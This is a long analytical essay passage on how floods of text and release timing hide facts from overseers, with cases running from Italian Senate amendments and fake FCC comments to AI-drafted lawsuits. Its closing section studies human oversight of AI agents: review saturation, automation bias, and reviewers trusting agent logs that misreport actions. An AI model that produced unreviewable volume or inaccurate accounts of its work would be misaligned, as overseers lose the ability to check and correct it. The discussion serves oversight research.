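One of them, Margaret Roberts, later gave a broader account of Chinese censorship in her book *Censored*. According to New Books Network's summary, Roberts distinguishes three methods. *Fear* deters people with the threat of punishment, *friction* makes information slower or more expensive to reach, and *flooding* distracts or confuses people with other material. A determined person can get past friction and flooding, but most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so they don't try.

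Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that these two methods redirect people without making it obvious that censorship has affected them. That is an advantage over deleting posts, which tends to make people angry. Friction works less well in a crisis, when people are willing to look for hidden information. Roberts calls this the Achilles heel of friction in Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Flooding probably has the same weakness, since someone who wants news of a riot is unlikely to be distracted by a slogan about martyrs.

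### Eighty-two million amendments

In September 2015 the Italian Senate was debating a constitutional reform that would replace it with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League, submitted 82,730,460 amendments. The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015) reported that a computer program had generated them by changing a letter or a full stop in the same sentence. The rules required the Senate to print each one on a separate sheet, which would have used about 412 tonnes of paper.

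Calderoli wasn't hiding anything, and boasted of having beaten all the records. The amendments were meant to make the Senate's work impossible unless the government gave way. Luigi Zanda, who led the governing party's senators, told the chamber that Calderoli had openly described the amendments as a way to get part of what he wanted into the reform.

The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled on the amendments on 29 September. Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), the official transcript, shows that he could have used the narrower argument that they had arrived electronically without handwritten signatures, but he chose not to. Senate staff had already sorted and numbered the 72 million amendments that remained after Calderoli withdrew some, so Grasso did not argue that senators couldn't get hold of the texts.

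Instead, Grasso reasoned that the Senate's president has to assess every amendment within the Senate's timetable. Assessing these would take about 17 years, at roughly six seconds each, day and night. He therefore declared them *irricevibili*, meaning that the Senate could not accept them for consideration, without judging their content. The Senate still had some 385,000 other amendments to deal with, according to Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill* (2015).

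Several senators who had no part in the 82 million amendments objected to the precedent. Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement asked who would decide how many amendments were too many. He said a president might refuse 1,000 if the Senate had only a day, or 100 if it had a few hours. He feared that somebody would one day use the ruling to silence a small opposition. Grasso replied that Crimi's party had filed 117 amendments and the League about 85 million, and that anyone could see the difference.

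Grasso was surely right that 85 million amendments were too many, but he didn't say where the limit was. Another senator, Loredana De Petris, pointed out that the ruling either set the maximum at 82 million or left it to the president's discretion. Such discretion is dangerous because a majority in a hurry can create the shortage of time that makes an opposition's amendments look excessive.

The senators discussed two rules that would avoid this problem. Grasso mentioned that in Italy's lower house, each party can be asked to choose its most important amendments, with the number allowed in proportion to the party's size. This limits the total but lets the minority decide which of its amendments the house considers. Zanda wanted to make submitting an amendment take some effort again by having senators sign each one by hand, which would have taken Calderoli 13 years of continuous signing at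 five seconds a signature.

The flood of amendments didn't stop the reform. Within a week, the Senate had moved on to Article 6 and was voting down one of the League's remaining amendments (ANSA, 2015). Italian voters rejected the reform in a referendum in December 2016.

### A docket of 22 million comments

Grasso could refuse the amendments because they all came from one party and nobody thought they were sincere. An American agency flooded with public comments on a new rule has a harder task, because it has to consider the comments and some may come from real people.

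In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The agency received 21.7 million comments in four months. Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 6% were unique. Seven texts made up 38% of the total, and six of them opposed the rules. About 57% of the comments came with duplicate or temporary email addresses, which made it hard to tell who had sent them.

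An investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million of the comments were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes a secret campaign by a group representing large internet providers that was responsible for about 8.5 million comments. ProMarket (2021) considers this perhaps the most extensive case of fraudulent comments in American regulatory history. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used automated software and invented names to submit 7.7 million comments, The Daily Beast reported.

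Most of these comments were duplicates, so an official could learn the contents of about eight million of them by spending a few minutes on the seven most common texts. The 6% that were unique still amounted to 1.3 million, which would take one person about 11 years of full-time work to read at a minute each. Repeated wording made most of the campaign easy to recognize, but AI can now word every comment differently.

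Researchers at Stanford removed the automated comments, which left about 800,000 unique ones. They read 1,000 of these, and all but three opposed the FCC's plan, according to Cavanagh (2018). Reading 1,000 comments takes about 17 hours at a minute each, so the FCC could have learned with fairly little work what people who wrote their own comments thought.

But an agency is supposed to respond to arguments, not count votes. A sample of the comments would probably miss the one from an engineer who has noticed a technical flaw in the plan, even though it might deserve more attention than a million others.

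The flood probably did more harm to the people who wrote their own comments than to the FCC, which repealed the rules that December. When most comments are fake, an agency that wants to ignore its critics can call the whole docket unreliable. The student, who wanted to keep net neutrality, may therefore have made it easier for the FCC to ignore others who wanted the same.

### Whether these tactics are a sign of authoritarian rule

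A government that times the release of bad news or floods the public with information can still claim to be open. Some people therefore suspect that such tactics are an early sign of authoritarian rule, and two well-known accounts of modern autocracy give this some support.

The legal scholar Ozan Varol argued in *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) that rulers after the Cold War learned to avoid open repression because it had become more damaging to them. They stay in power with the same legal tools that democracies use, such as libel suits and election laws, which makes the abuse harder to recognise. Publishing an embarrassing report deep inside a longer one would fit this approach, since it breaks no law and looks like transparency.

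In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman describe rulers who depend less on terror than on persuading the public that they are competent. These rulers use propaganda, imitate democratic institutions, and buy off or censor the better-informed people who could expose them. They have a strong reason to keep bad news from the public while appearing to publish it.

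Both accounts explain why a modern autocrat would want to use flooding or carefully timed announcements, though neither is mainly about these tactics. They don't show whether governments that use such tactics tend to be autocratic.

Many of those governments are democratic. Jo Moore worked for an elected British government, and American presidents seem to have timed some of their executive orders. *Red Herrings* (Belguise, 2023) models an elected politician who distracts voters with an irrelevant story while running for re-election. People outside government also flood overseers. Calderoli was in opposition, and the fake comments to the FCC came from companies and a student.

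A ruler whom nobody can check also has less need of these tactics. The transport ministry hides the fan test because parliament could cut its budget. If parliament had no such power, the ministry could simply withhold the report, or publish it openly and ignore the complaints. The American evidence fits this, since the timing pattern appeared only when the other party controlled Congress. Heavy use of these tactics could therefore mean that a country's overseers are still strong enough to worry the government.

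The Chinese government floods social media even though no legislature or court can remove it from power, which seems to contradict this argument. But King and colleagues think its leaders fear a popular uprising. Protesters can act as a check where official overseers can't, so even an autocrat has a reason to distract them. The Chinese government also censors and punishes people, so an observer hardly needs the flooding to tell what kind of government it is.

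These tactics alone are weak evidence that a government is becoming authoritarian, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance at 10%. If 90% of governments becoming authoritarian use these tactics and 80% of other governments do too, seeing them raises the chance only to about 11%. Now suppose the government also prosecutes reporters who find the buried facts, which 60% of governments becoming authoritarian do but only 2% of others. If the two signs are independent within each group, the chance rises to about 79%.

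The tactics can still damage a democracy even if people can infer little from them about who is using them. In Justice Everywhere's *'Flooding the zone' and the politics of attention*, the philosopher Zsolt Kapelner argues that flooding is inherently antidemocratic, whatever the content, because it destroys the public's ability to concentrate on the issues that matter. That seems too strong for a government that just makes many announcements at once, but it is a fair criticism of one that does so to confuse people, which an elected government can do for years without becoming authoritarian.

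How a government treats people who get through the material anyway is more telling. In a working democracy, release timing and flooding mostly delay scrutiny, because a reporter or an opposition party can return to the facts later and somebody can act on them. To make the effect last, a government has to stop those people too, by punishing them or by weakening the courts and legislatures that would listen to them.

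If the committee's researchers find the fan test and the minister has to answer for it in parliament, the ministry's misconduct is fairly ordinary. It is much more worrying if the newspaper that prints the story then faces a tax investigation and parliament loses its power to summon ministers. Going by Varol's argument, each of these steps might be lawful and have a plausible excuse, so an observer would need to look at them together.

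## What changes when text costs almost nothing to write

Calderoli's 82 million amendments were all versions of one sentence, so anyone could see they were a single trick. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make the same point in thousands of different ways, or add a hundred plausible pages to a report. This should help anyone who wants to bury a fact or keep an overseer busy.

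The argument that AI makes concealment easier has four premises:

1. AI makes writing nearly free.
2. Reading doesn't become cheaper at the same rate.
3. Overseers can't simply refuse or ignore what they receive.
4. Software can forecast how much attention people will pay, and pick a release date accordingly.

Premises 1 to 3 together would make burying and flooding easier, in line with Persson's result that readers are worse off once sending takes little enough effort. Premise 4 is about release timing and could be true even if the others were false. Most of the evidence comes from people writing to institutions from outside, such as lobbyists, litigants and academics, who are rarely trying to hide anything.

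### How cheap writing has become

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

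Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, used it to organise the opposition. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

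The agency's staff contacted 172 of the named senders to check that they knew about the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two had sent their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five people were typical of the senders of all 20,000 emails, the share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

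It isn't clear that AI wrote any of this. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using it in this campaign, although the company offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. Clevinger earlier described "grueling" outreach to more than half a million people, which would mean about one in 25 agreed to send something. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe the denial.

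It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has a strong incentive to make that claim in an advertisement. He later called the campaign one part of a larger effort that included almost 40 local governments. A federal prosecutor had also warned the board to expect a legal challenge if it penalised gas appliances.

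By about March 2026, Takemura reported, nobody had opened a formal investigation. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica, reports that 22 elected officials asked for one. They also wanted it to cover a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where at least ten emails carried the names of people who had not agreed to send them. Since 2019, California has required automated accounts to identify themselves as bots when they try to influence people about politics, but the law doesn't mention AI and may not apply to an email that a company sends in a real person's name.

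Courts provide better evidence that AI has made writing easier. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, the journalist Michelle Kim (2026) describes Anand Shah and Joshua Levy's study of 4.5 million American federal civil cases. People without lawyers brought 11% of the cases in 2022 and 16.8% in 2025, and the number of filings in such cases more than doubled. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 1% of the documents from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026.

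Those figures don't quite fit together, because if filings have doubled, about half of them are additional, far more than 18%. Pangram may miss drafts that people have edited, and some people probably take a chatbot's advice and then write the document themselves. Something other than AI may also be bringing people to court. In Vermont, for example, cases filed without a lawyer rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to more than 1,100 in 2024. A popular Reddit post explained how to sue the immigration service in Vermont with a chatbot's help, but it appeared in December 2024, too late to explain most of that year's cases.

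Academic journals have seen a similar rise. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes a study of the journal *Organization Science* by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues, which found that submissions increased by 42% after ChatGPT came out. Submissions with little or no AI text fell over the same period, so some of the AI-assisted papers must have replaced papers that people would have written without AI. The post also mentions Raphael Wimmer, a German researcher who used an AI tool that took 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed.

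In the broadest survey, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in which demand on a government service surged and officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text and then mostly handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the surges, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed.

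Writing now takes almost no effort, but sending still takes some work, and a campaign posing as 20,000 people needs 20,000 names. More importantly, the effort of writing never held most concealers back. The transport ministry already had the 40,000 maintenance files it sent to the committee, and nobody needed a language model to produce the fake comments on net neutrality in 2017.

Cheap writing matters more when a sender needs new material that looks relevant. To expand a 600-page review to 6,000 pages, a ministry would once have had to pay people to write the other 5,400. AI can now explain the ministry's ventilation standards accurately and at any length.

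### Reading has become cheaper too

AI can also read documents, and many public bodies already use it to do so. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* describes a language model that summarises comments on planning documents, trained on more than 100,000 earlier submissions. Nelson City Council (2025), in New Zealand, disclosed that it had spent $20,000 on a tool that analyses residents' submissions and automates the replies. If a tool at that price worked on maintenance files, the transport committee would pay $10 for each of the 2,000 hours it would otherwise spend reading.

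A newspaper can also have a program check the ministry's website on weekends or at six in the evening before a holiday, but an editor still has to decide whether to run the story, and many readers will be away.

Reading, then, no longer has to take much time or money. But an overseer usually has to do more than read. A judge has to rule and an official has to answer for a decision, so somebody must check whether the text, or an AI summary of it, is right. The time needed for checking has fallen much more slowly, and bad drafts can increase it. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives say they now spend longer cleaning up AI-written text from members' staff than they would spend writing from scratch.

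Whether AI-written text is harder to read seems to depend on who would have written it otherwise. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones litigants write themselves, even though she has to watch for invented cases and quotations. Some of the motions litigants write themselves are handwritten and barely legible. At *Organization Science*, by contrast, Gartenberg and colleagues found that papers with more AI text had longer words and more jargon. Without AI, trained academics would have written that text themselves, and they presumably write better than most litigants.

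Readers can also save effort by leaving the reading to a chatbot. When the makers of Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, ran it on about 70,000 peer reviews for a major AI conference, it flagged 21% as entirely AI-generated. If that is right, many authors waited months for an expert's judgment and received a chatbot's instead. An overseer who relies on a chatbot in the same way keeps up with the volume of documents but may not notice anything in them.

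AI could also help institutions publish sooner, by indexing records and removing private details from them. The transport ministry could use it to release all 40,000 files well before parliament votes on its budget, with a good index so that researchers don't just get the same pile earlier. But a ministry that doesn't want the committee to find the fan test has no reason to hurry, so it would need a deadline as well as the software.

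### What overseers can refuse

In early 2026 the City of Sydney refused to extend the permit of Hyper Karting, a go-kart track on the fifth level of a car park. Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back* reports that planners wanted the track's 298 parking spaces back because nearby parking on grass was closing. The operator asked for a review and appealed to its customers on social media. With some help from AI, customers sent 3,682 submissions, nearly all in favour of the track. The operator pointed out that these came to 345,000 words and said council staff would need 45 days to read them.

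At 240 words a minute, 345,000 words take about 24 hours to read, or roughly three working days. The average submission was 94 words, which can be read in less than half a minute. Forty-five working days of seven and a half hours would allow five and a half minutes for each submission.

Staff would have to spend the rest of that time handling the submissions, which may mean logging each one, removing private details, noting which arguments it makes and sending a reply. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* describes a similar step at New Zealand's parliament, where staff check that every submission is relevant and not defamatory before a committee sees it. If the figure of five and a half minutes is right, a program that only read the submissions would save the council 7% of the work.

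But the 45-day figure came from the operator, not the council, and the operator had a reason to make it sound large. The city already had software for analysing submissions. Good Design Australia's *Sydney Your Say* says that the city's consultation platform replaced manual review of more than 10,000 written submissions and cut the analysis from weeks to days, although planning applications may follow a different process. City of Sydney's *Section 8.2 Review of Determination* (2026) shows that the case went to the planning panel on 6 May and that the panel decided it, so the submissions evidently didn't stop the council from working.

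The submissions also may not have been as unusual as they seemed. RadicalxChange gives the city's previous record as 800, but campaigners against an all-night McDonald's wrote in an update, *Council mtg re Maccas Wed 15 Oct 5pm*, that the council had received over 1,400 on that application.

Overseers vary greatly in how much they can refuse. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions for a while in 2023, when AI-written stories overwhelmed its editors. A court can't close, and American judges have to be charitable when reading filings from people without lawyers, however confusing the filings are. Sometimes the number of messages has legal consequences. In New South Wales, 50 objections send a major project to an independent commission. RenewEconomy's *Big battery in middle of Sydney forced to planning review* describes a battery project that received 59, of which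 12 came from a town of fewer than 500 people about 800 km away. Fifty objections are now very easy to produce with AI, although nobody suggested that AI wrote these, and some had spelling mistakes that a chatbot would have fixed.

Even bodies that must consider what they receive have found ways to refuse some of it, as Grasso did in the Italian Senate. Schmitz and colleagues describe German and Japanese authorities that dismissed consultation responses in batches, and Japanese officials who blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. These measures appear to have worked, and Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain on governments to be moderate so far.

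An overseer that has asked for documents, such as the transport committee, can hardly refuse them, but it can insist that the ministry sort the 40,000 files first. Rule 34 imposes a similar requirement in American courts. The committee cannot make 40,000 members of the public sort what they send.

### Software that picks the date

The claim that AI will improve release timing rests on what software could do, not on a documented case of someone using it to hide bad news. The 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected don't support it, because they concern what people send to governments, not when governments publish. Outsiders would also find a case hard to recognise, since a release date chosen by a program looks the same as one chosen by a person.

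Human planners already forecast attention fairly well. Blair's officials used the Grid to do this, and companies used the Federal Reserve's published calendar. A program could react within minutes to a surprise that fills the news, such as an earthquake, but it would not be much faster than Jo Moore was.

Software might help more where people judge timing badly. Companies that saved bad earnings news for Fridays may have misjudged how much attention it would get, and a program trained on article counts and download figures might have recommended the busiest reporting days instead. Software would also make planning release dates affordable for a small agency that can't pay someone to track distracting events such as cup finals.

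A program could time the release of bad news without anyone intending it. Suppose the ministry lets software schedule its publications and sets it to minimise complaints. The software might start publishing failed inspection reports just before holidays, because fewer people complain then. Like an honest agency's disordered files, this would become concealment only once a manager noticed the pattern and didn't change the settings.

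### Most of these floods hide nothing

The go-kart customers wanted the council to notice them and owed it no information. The same is true of most people who sue with a chatbot's help. Schmitz and colleagues found that most of the cases they studied involved ordinary users acting in good faith. Some people were dishonest for personal gain, such as those in Brazil who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A few cases involved organised campaigns that sent masses of information requests or challenges to voters' registrations.

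If CiviClick sent emails in the names of people who knew nothing about them, it deceived the board by making opposition to the rules look larger than it was, rather than by hiding facts. The agency could expose this by asking the people named as senders.

These cases show that AI can produce more text than an overseer expected, but they are only indirect evidence about concealment. They are relevant because reading the mail takes up the overseer's time. A planning officer who spends a month reading mail about go-karts has less time for a developer's 900-page traffic study. The developer benefits without doing anything, much as a minister does when a big news day draws attention elsewhere.

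### Identity checks, length limits and charges

South Coast officials are considering a secure portal for comments. Checking identities would stop campaigns from using people's names without permission and let officials limit each person to one comment or a few claims. It would also make commenting harder for people who lack the right documents or have good reason not to give their names, such as an employee commenting on an employer's pollution. Identity checks wouldn't prevent a flood of comments from real people. Hyper Karting has had more than 500,000 visitors since 2021, so it could easily have found 3,682 real people to comment.

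A length limit is easy to enforce and suits cases like those in Germany's social courts, where some AI-assisted letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. It wouldn't have affected the go-kart submissions, which were 94 words each. It mostly burdens people with complicated cases, although a chatbot can help them shorten what they write. A strict limit would also give a ministry an excuse to leave out the fan test. It makes more sense to limit the length of a summary and require the full record as well.

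A third option is to charge for each message. The economist Van Zandt argued that as communication becomes cheaper, receivers' attention becomes the main bottleneck. A surcharge, or an auction for that attention, shifts the work of screening messages from receivers to senders. This can save effort overall because senders already know what their messages contain, while receivers have to open them to find out.

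Van Zandt showed that when communication is already cheap, raising its cost benefits most receivers, though those who were never overloaded presumably just get fewer useful messages. All the senders benefit too if they get the extra money back in equal payments, regardless of how much each sends, or if they know accurately enough who would value their messages.

A charge for commenting in public consultations would partly measure wealth. At $1 a comment, the campaign against the California rules would have cost an extra $20,000, which an industry group would hardly notice. At $20 a comment, it would have cost an extra $400,000, but a fee the campaign could still afford would have kept many residents from commenting. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because of AI-written ones. Charging welfare applicants is illegal in many places, and Schmitz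 and colleagues warn that fees and similar obstacles mainly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. AI has only recently helped many of them to apply.

An institution can also require effort instead of a fee. DSHR's Blog describes a computer protocol in which requesting a service takes more work than supplying it, so a flood of requests burdens the attacker more than the victim. Zanda's idea of requiring handwritten signatures on amendments likewise demanded effort from senators. Requiring people to appear in person would also work, but it would be hardest on those who are ill or can't get time off.

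Charging the institution that owes the information is less promising. Van Zandt's argument depends on the sender using its knowledge of the message to decide what is worth sending. The ministry knows which file contains the fan test, and if it had to pay for every page, it would leave that file out first.

### AI triage and AI-text detectors

With AI triage, software sorts or summarises everything first and people read only part of it. In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded to a surge by introducing AI tools, usually for a single step. The institution pays for the software, which seems fairer than charging the public, and nobody has to write less. But a sender with an unusual point loses out if the software misses it or puts it in the wrong group.

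RadicalxChange, which promotes new methods of democratic participation, recommends tools that identify positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view from one group. This would remove most of the reward for flooding, but it also means that 3,682 sincere go-kart fans would count for about as much as a few dozen. A campaign could still cheat by inventing people who disagree about everything except its cause, and language models are good at writing in different voices. RadicalxChange relies on checking where messages come from to catch this, so its proposal has some of the same drawbacks as identity checks.

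Detectors such as Pangram try to identify AI-written text so that institutions can reject it or read it last. But most overseers need to know whether a text is accurate, and detectors don't measure that. Rejecting AI-written text could discard an accurate complaint about a landlord because a chatbot wrote it, while letting through a false medical certificate written by a person. Detectors also make mistakes. If one wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, an agency that rejected every flagged comment would lose 200 out of 20,000 human-written ones.

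In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human from machine writing. They note that the rich have always been able to hire people to write for them, and think it is good that AI now offers everyone similar help. A ban on AI text would take that help away from people who struggle with legal language or are writing in their second language, while lobbyists could go back to paying writers.

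DSHR's Blog suggests that journals should reject papers that score above a certain level on an AI detector, while letting authors run the same detector before they submit. This is fairer to honest authors who fear a false accusation, but it also lets dishonest ones keep rewording a fake paper until it passes.

The rule at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, seems better to me. It bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear proof that they didn't check what the AI wrote, such as references to works that don't exist. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed outlet must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. Careful authors can use as much AI as they like, and most of the burden falls on people who send others text they haven't read. But volunteer moderators still have to find the fake references.

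## AI systems that produce more than their overseers can check

Most of the AI-written text that reaches councils and courts comes from outsiders, but AI systems also write for the people who supervise them and are responsible for what they do. An *AI agent*, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little human help, may produce the finished work, a log of its actions and a summary of that log. Its supervisor has to decide whether to accept the work, usually without time to read everything.

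### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Developers download Bun more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so has a reason to present the project favourably.

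The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days and produced just over a million lines, about 92,000 a day. Someone reading 300 lines an hour would need about 3,400 hours to read the new code, more than a year and a half of full-time work.

Tests did much of the checking. Bun already had a test suite that worked regardless of which language Bun was written in, with about 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. Sumner adopted the new code only after it passed the whole suite on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

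Other copies of Claude did most of the reading. Two of them reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning, with instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read the translation guide, monitored the output, and compared much of the new code with the old, partly to check whether the reviewers were catching real differences.

The translation introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. The Zig program always ran an instruction inside that line, but the Rust program ran it only in the debugging version and skipped it in the released one. Someone comparing the code side by side could easily have missed the difference.

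Nineteen known bugs in a million lines of code is a good result, but translating a program is unusually easy to oversee because the old program defines the right answer and the tests already exist. An AI system that decides benefit claims or drafts safety reports has no such test suite, so human readers have to do more of the checking.

### Oversight saturation

*Oversight saturation* is the state in which an AI system acts or writes faster than its human overseers can review. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, include it among the ways in which systems of several agents can fail. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

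*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs in a given period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs for each one, and *C* is the reviewing time available. An agent that makes 200 changes a day, each needing 15 minutes, takes up 50 hours of reviewing a day, or about seven people. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays saturation by only 2.6 years.

Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A company that runs its own agents could have them do less, but it may be reluctant to slow them to the speed of its reviewers because it uses them to get more done.

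In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of saturation in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor nearly tripled, while the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line fell by more than half. Reviewers therefore seem to write about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has improved, or that AI tools now catch problems before a person sees them.

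Overload can also make people worse at reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on several ways this happens. Suppose the transport ministry has an agent draft its tunnel inspection reports, and an engineer approves them.

1. **Automation bias.** The engineer tends to accept the agent's conclusions, even when they are wrong.
2. **Approval fatigue.** The agent asks for permission so often that the engineer stops paying close attention to the requests.
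3. **Disengagement.** Since the agent rarely needs help, the engineer loses track of what it is doing and can't step in quickly when something goes wrong.
4. **Loss of skill.** After a few years without doing inspections, the engineer is less able to recognise a bad one.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on separate studies of these effects, so the effects have not been measured as a sequence. The evidence on skill includes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues also cite. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who did not.

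If these effects are strong, *C* shrinks as people come to rely on the system, and saturation could occur even if the agent's output never increased.

### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

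Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, blocked actions such as deleting files, and agreed on a plan with the agent, often splitting the job into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which was hard because they hadn't written the code. If they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

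To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and each one "looked legit".

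Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems right, since nobody can read everything. But each one can let problems go unnoticed, such as code that departs from the plan or behaviour that the tests don't cover. The developers in the study mostly gave their agents small tasks. They would presumably have to rely on shortcuts more for jobs the size of the Bun translation.

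### Feeling confident while missing errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment showing that people can be poor judges of their own checking. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a *silent defect*, an error the check didn't catch, in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

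Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

The time reviewers spent was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed it and 5.8 when they missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked also differed somewhat. A manager deciding whether to rely on a review would therefore learn more by asking how long it took than by asking whether the reviewer is sure.

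A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and overall participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, people overseeing an agent that is usually right will have little reason to stay alert for its occasional mistakes.

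Reading the agent's log instead of its output brings similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 out of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. A participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although there were only two.

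For the last study, the researchers built a new display with a checklist of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions, and links to the evidence for each. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the ordinary log. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%, and participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

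*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labelling, and the study covers what agents overlooked, not what people overlooked. The results suggest that a separate reader, human or AI, could catch many failures by looking for evidence that contradicts the agent's conclusions.

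### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to check whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. An independent auditor picks a piece of work at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to model training. The auditor studies it and then calls in the people responsible at short notice.

In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they have to explain how the work functions, why they chose that design, what they found and how it can fail. They may not use AI to answer. No single person has to know everything, but for each important part there must be somebody who can answer for it and who understood it when they approved it. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody else in the industry could either.

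If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to bluff.

The auditor needs only a sample. If the responsible people fail to understand a share *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits will find at least one failure is

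1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

When *f*, the share of the work that staff don't understand, is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they don't understand, but when *f* is 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A clean record can be misleading, because staff who didn't understand a tenth of the work would still pass all 17 audits about one time in six.

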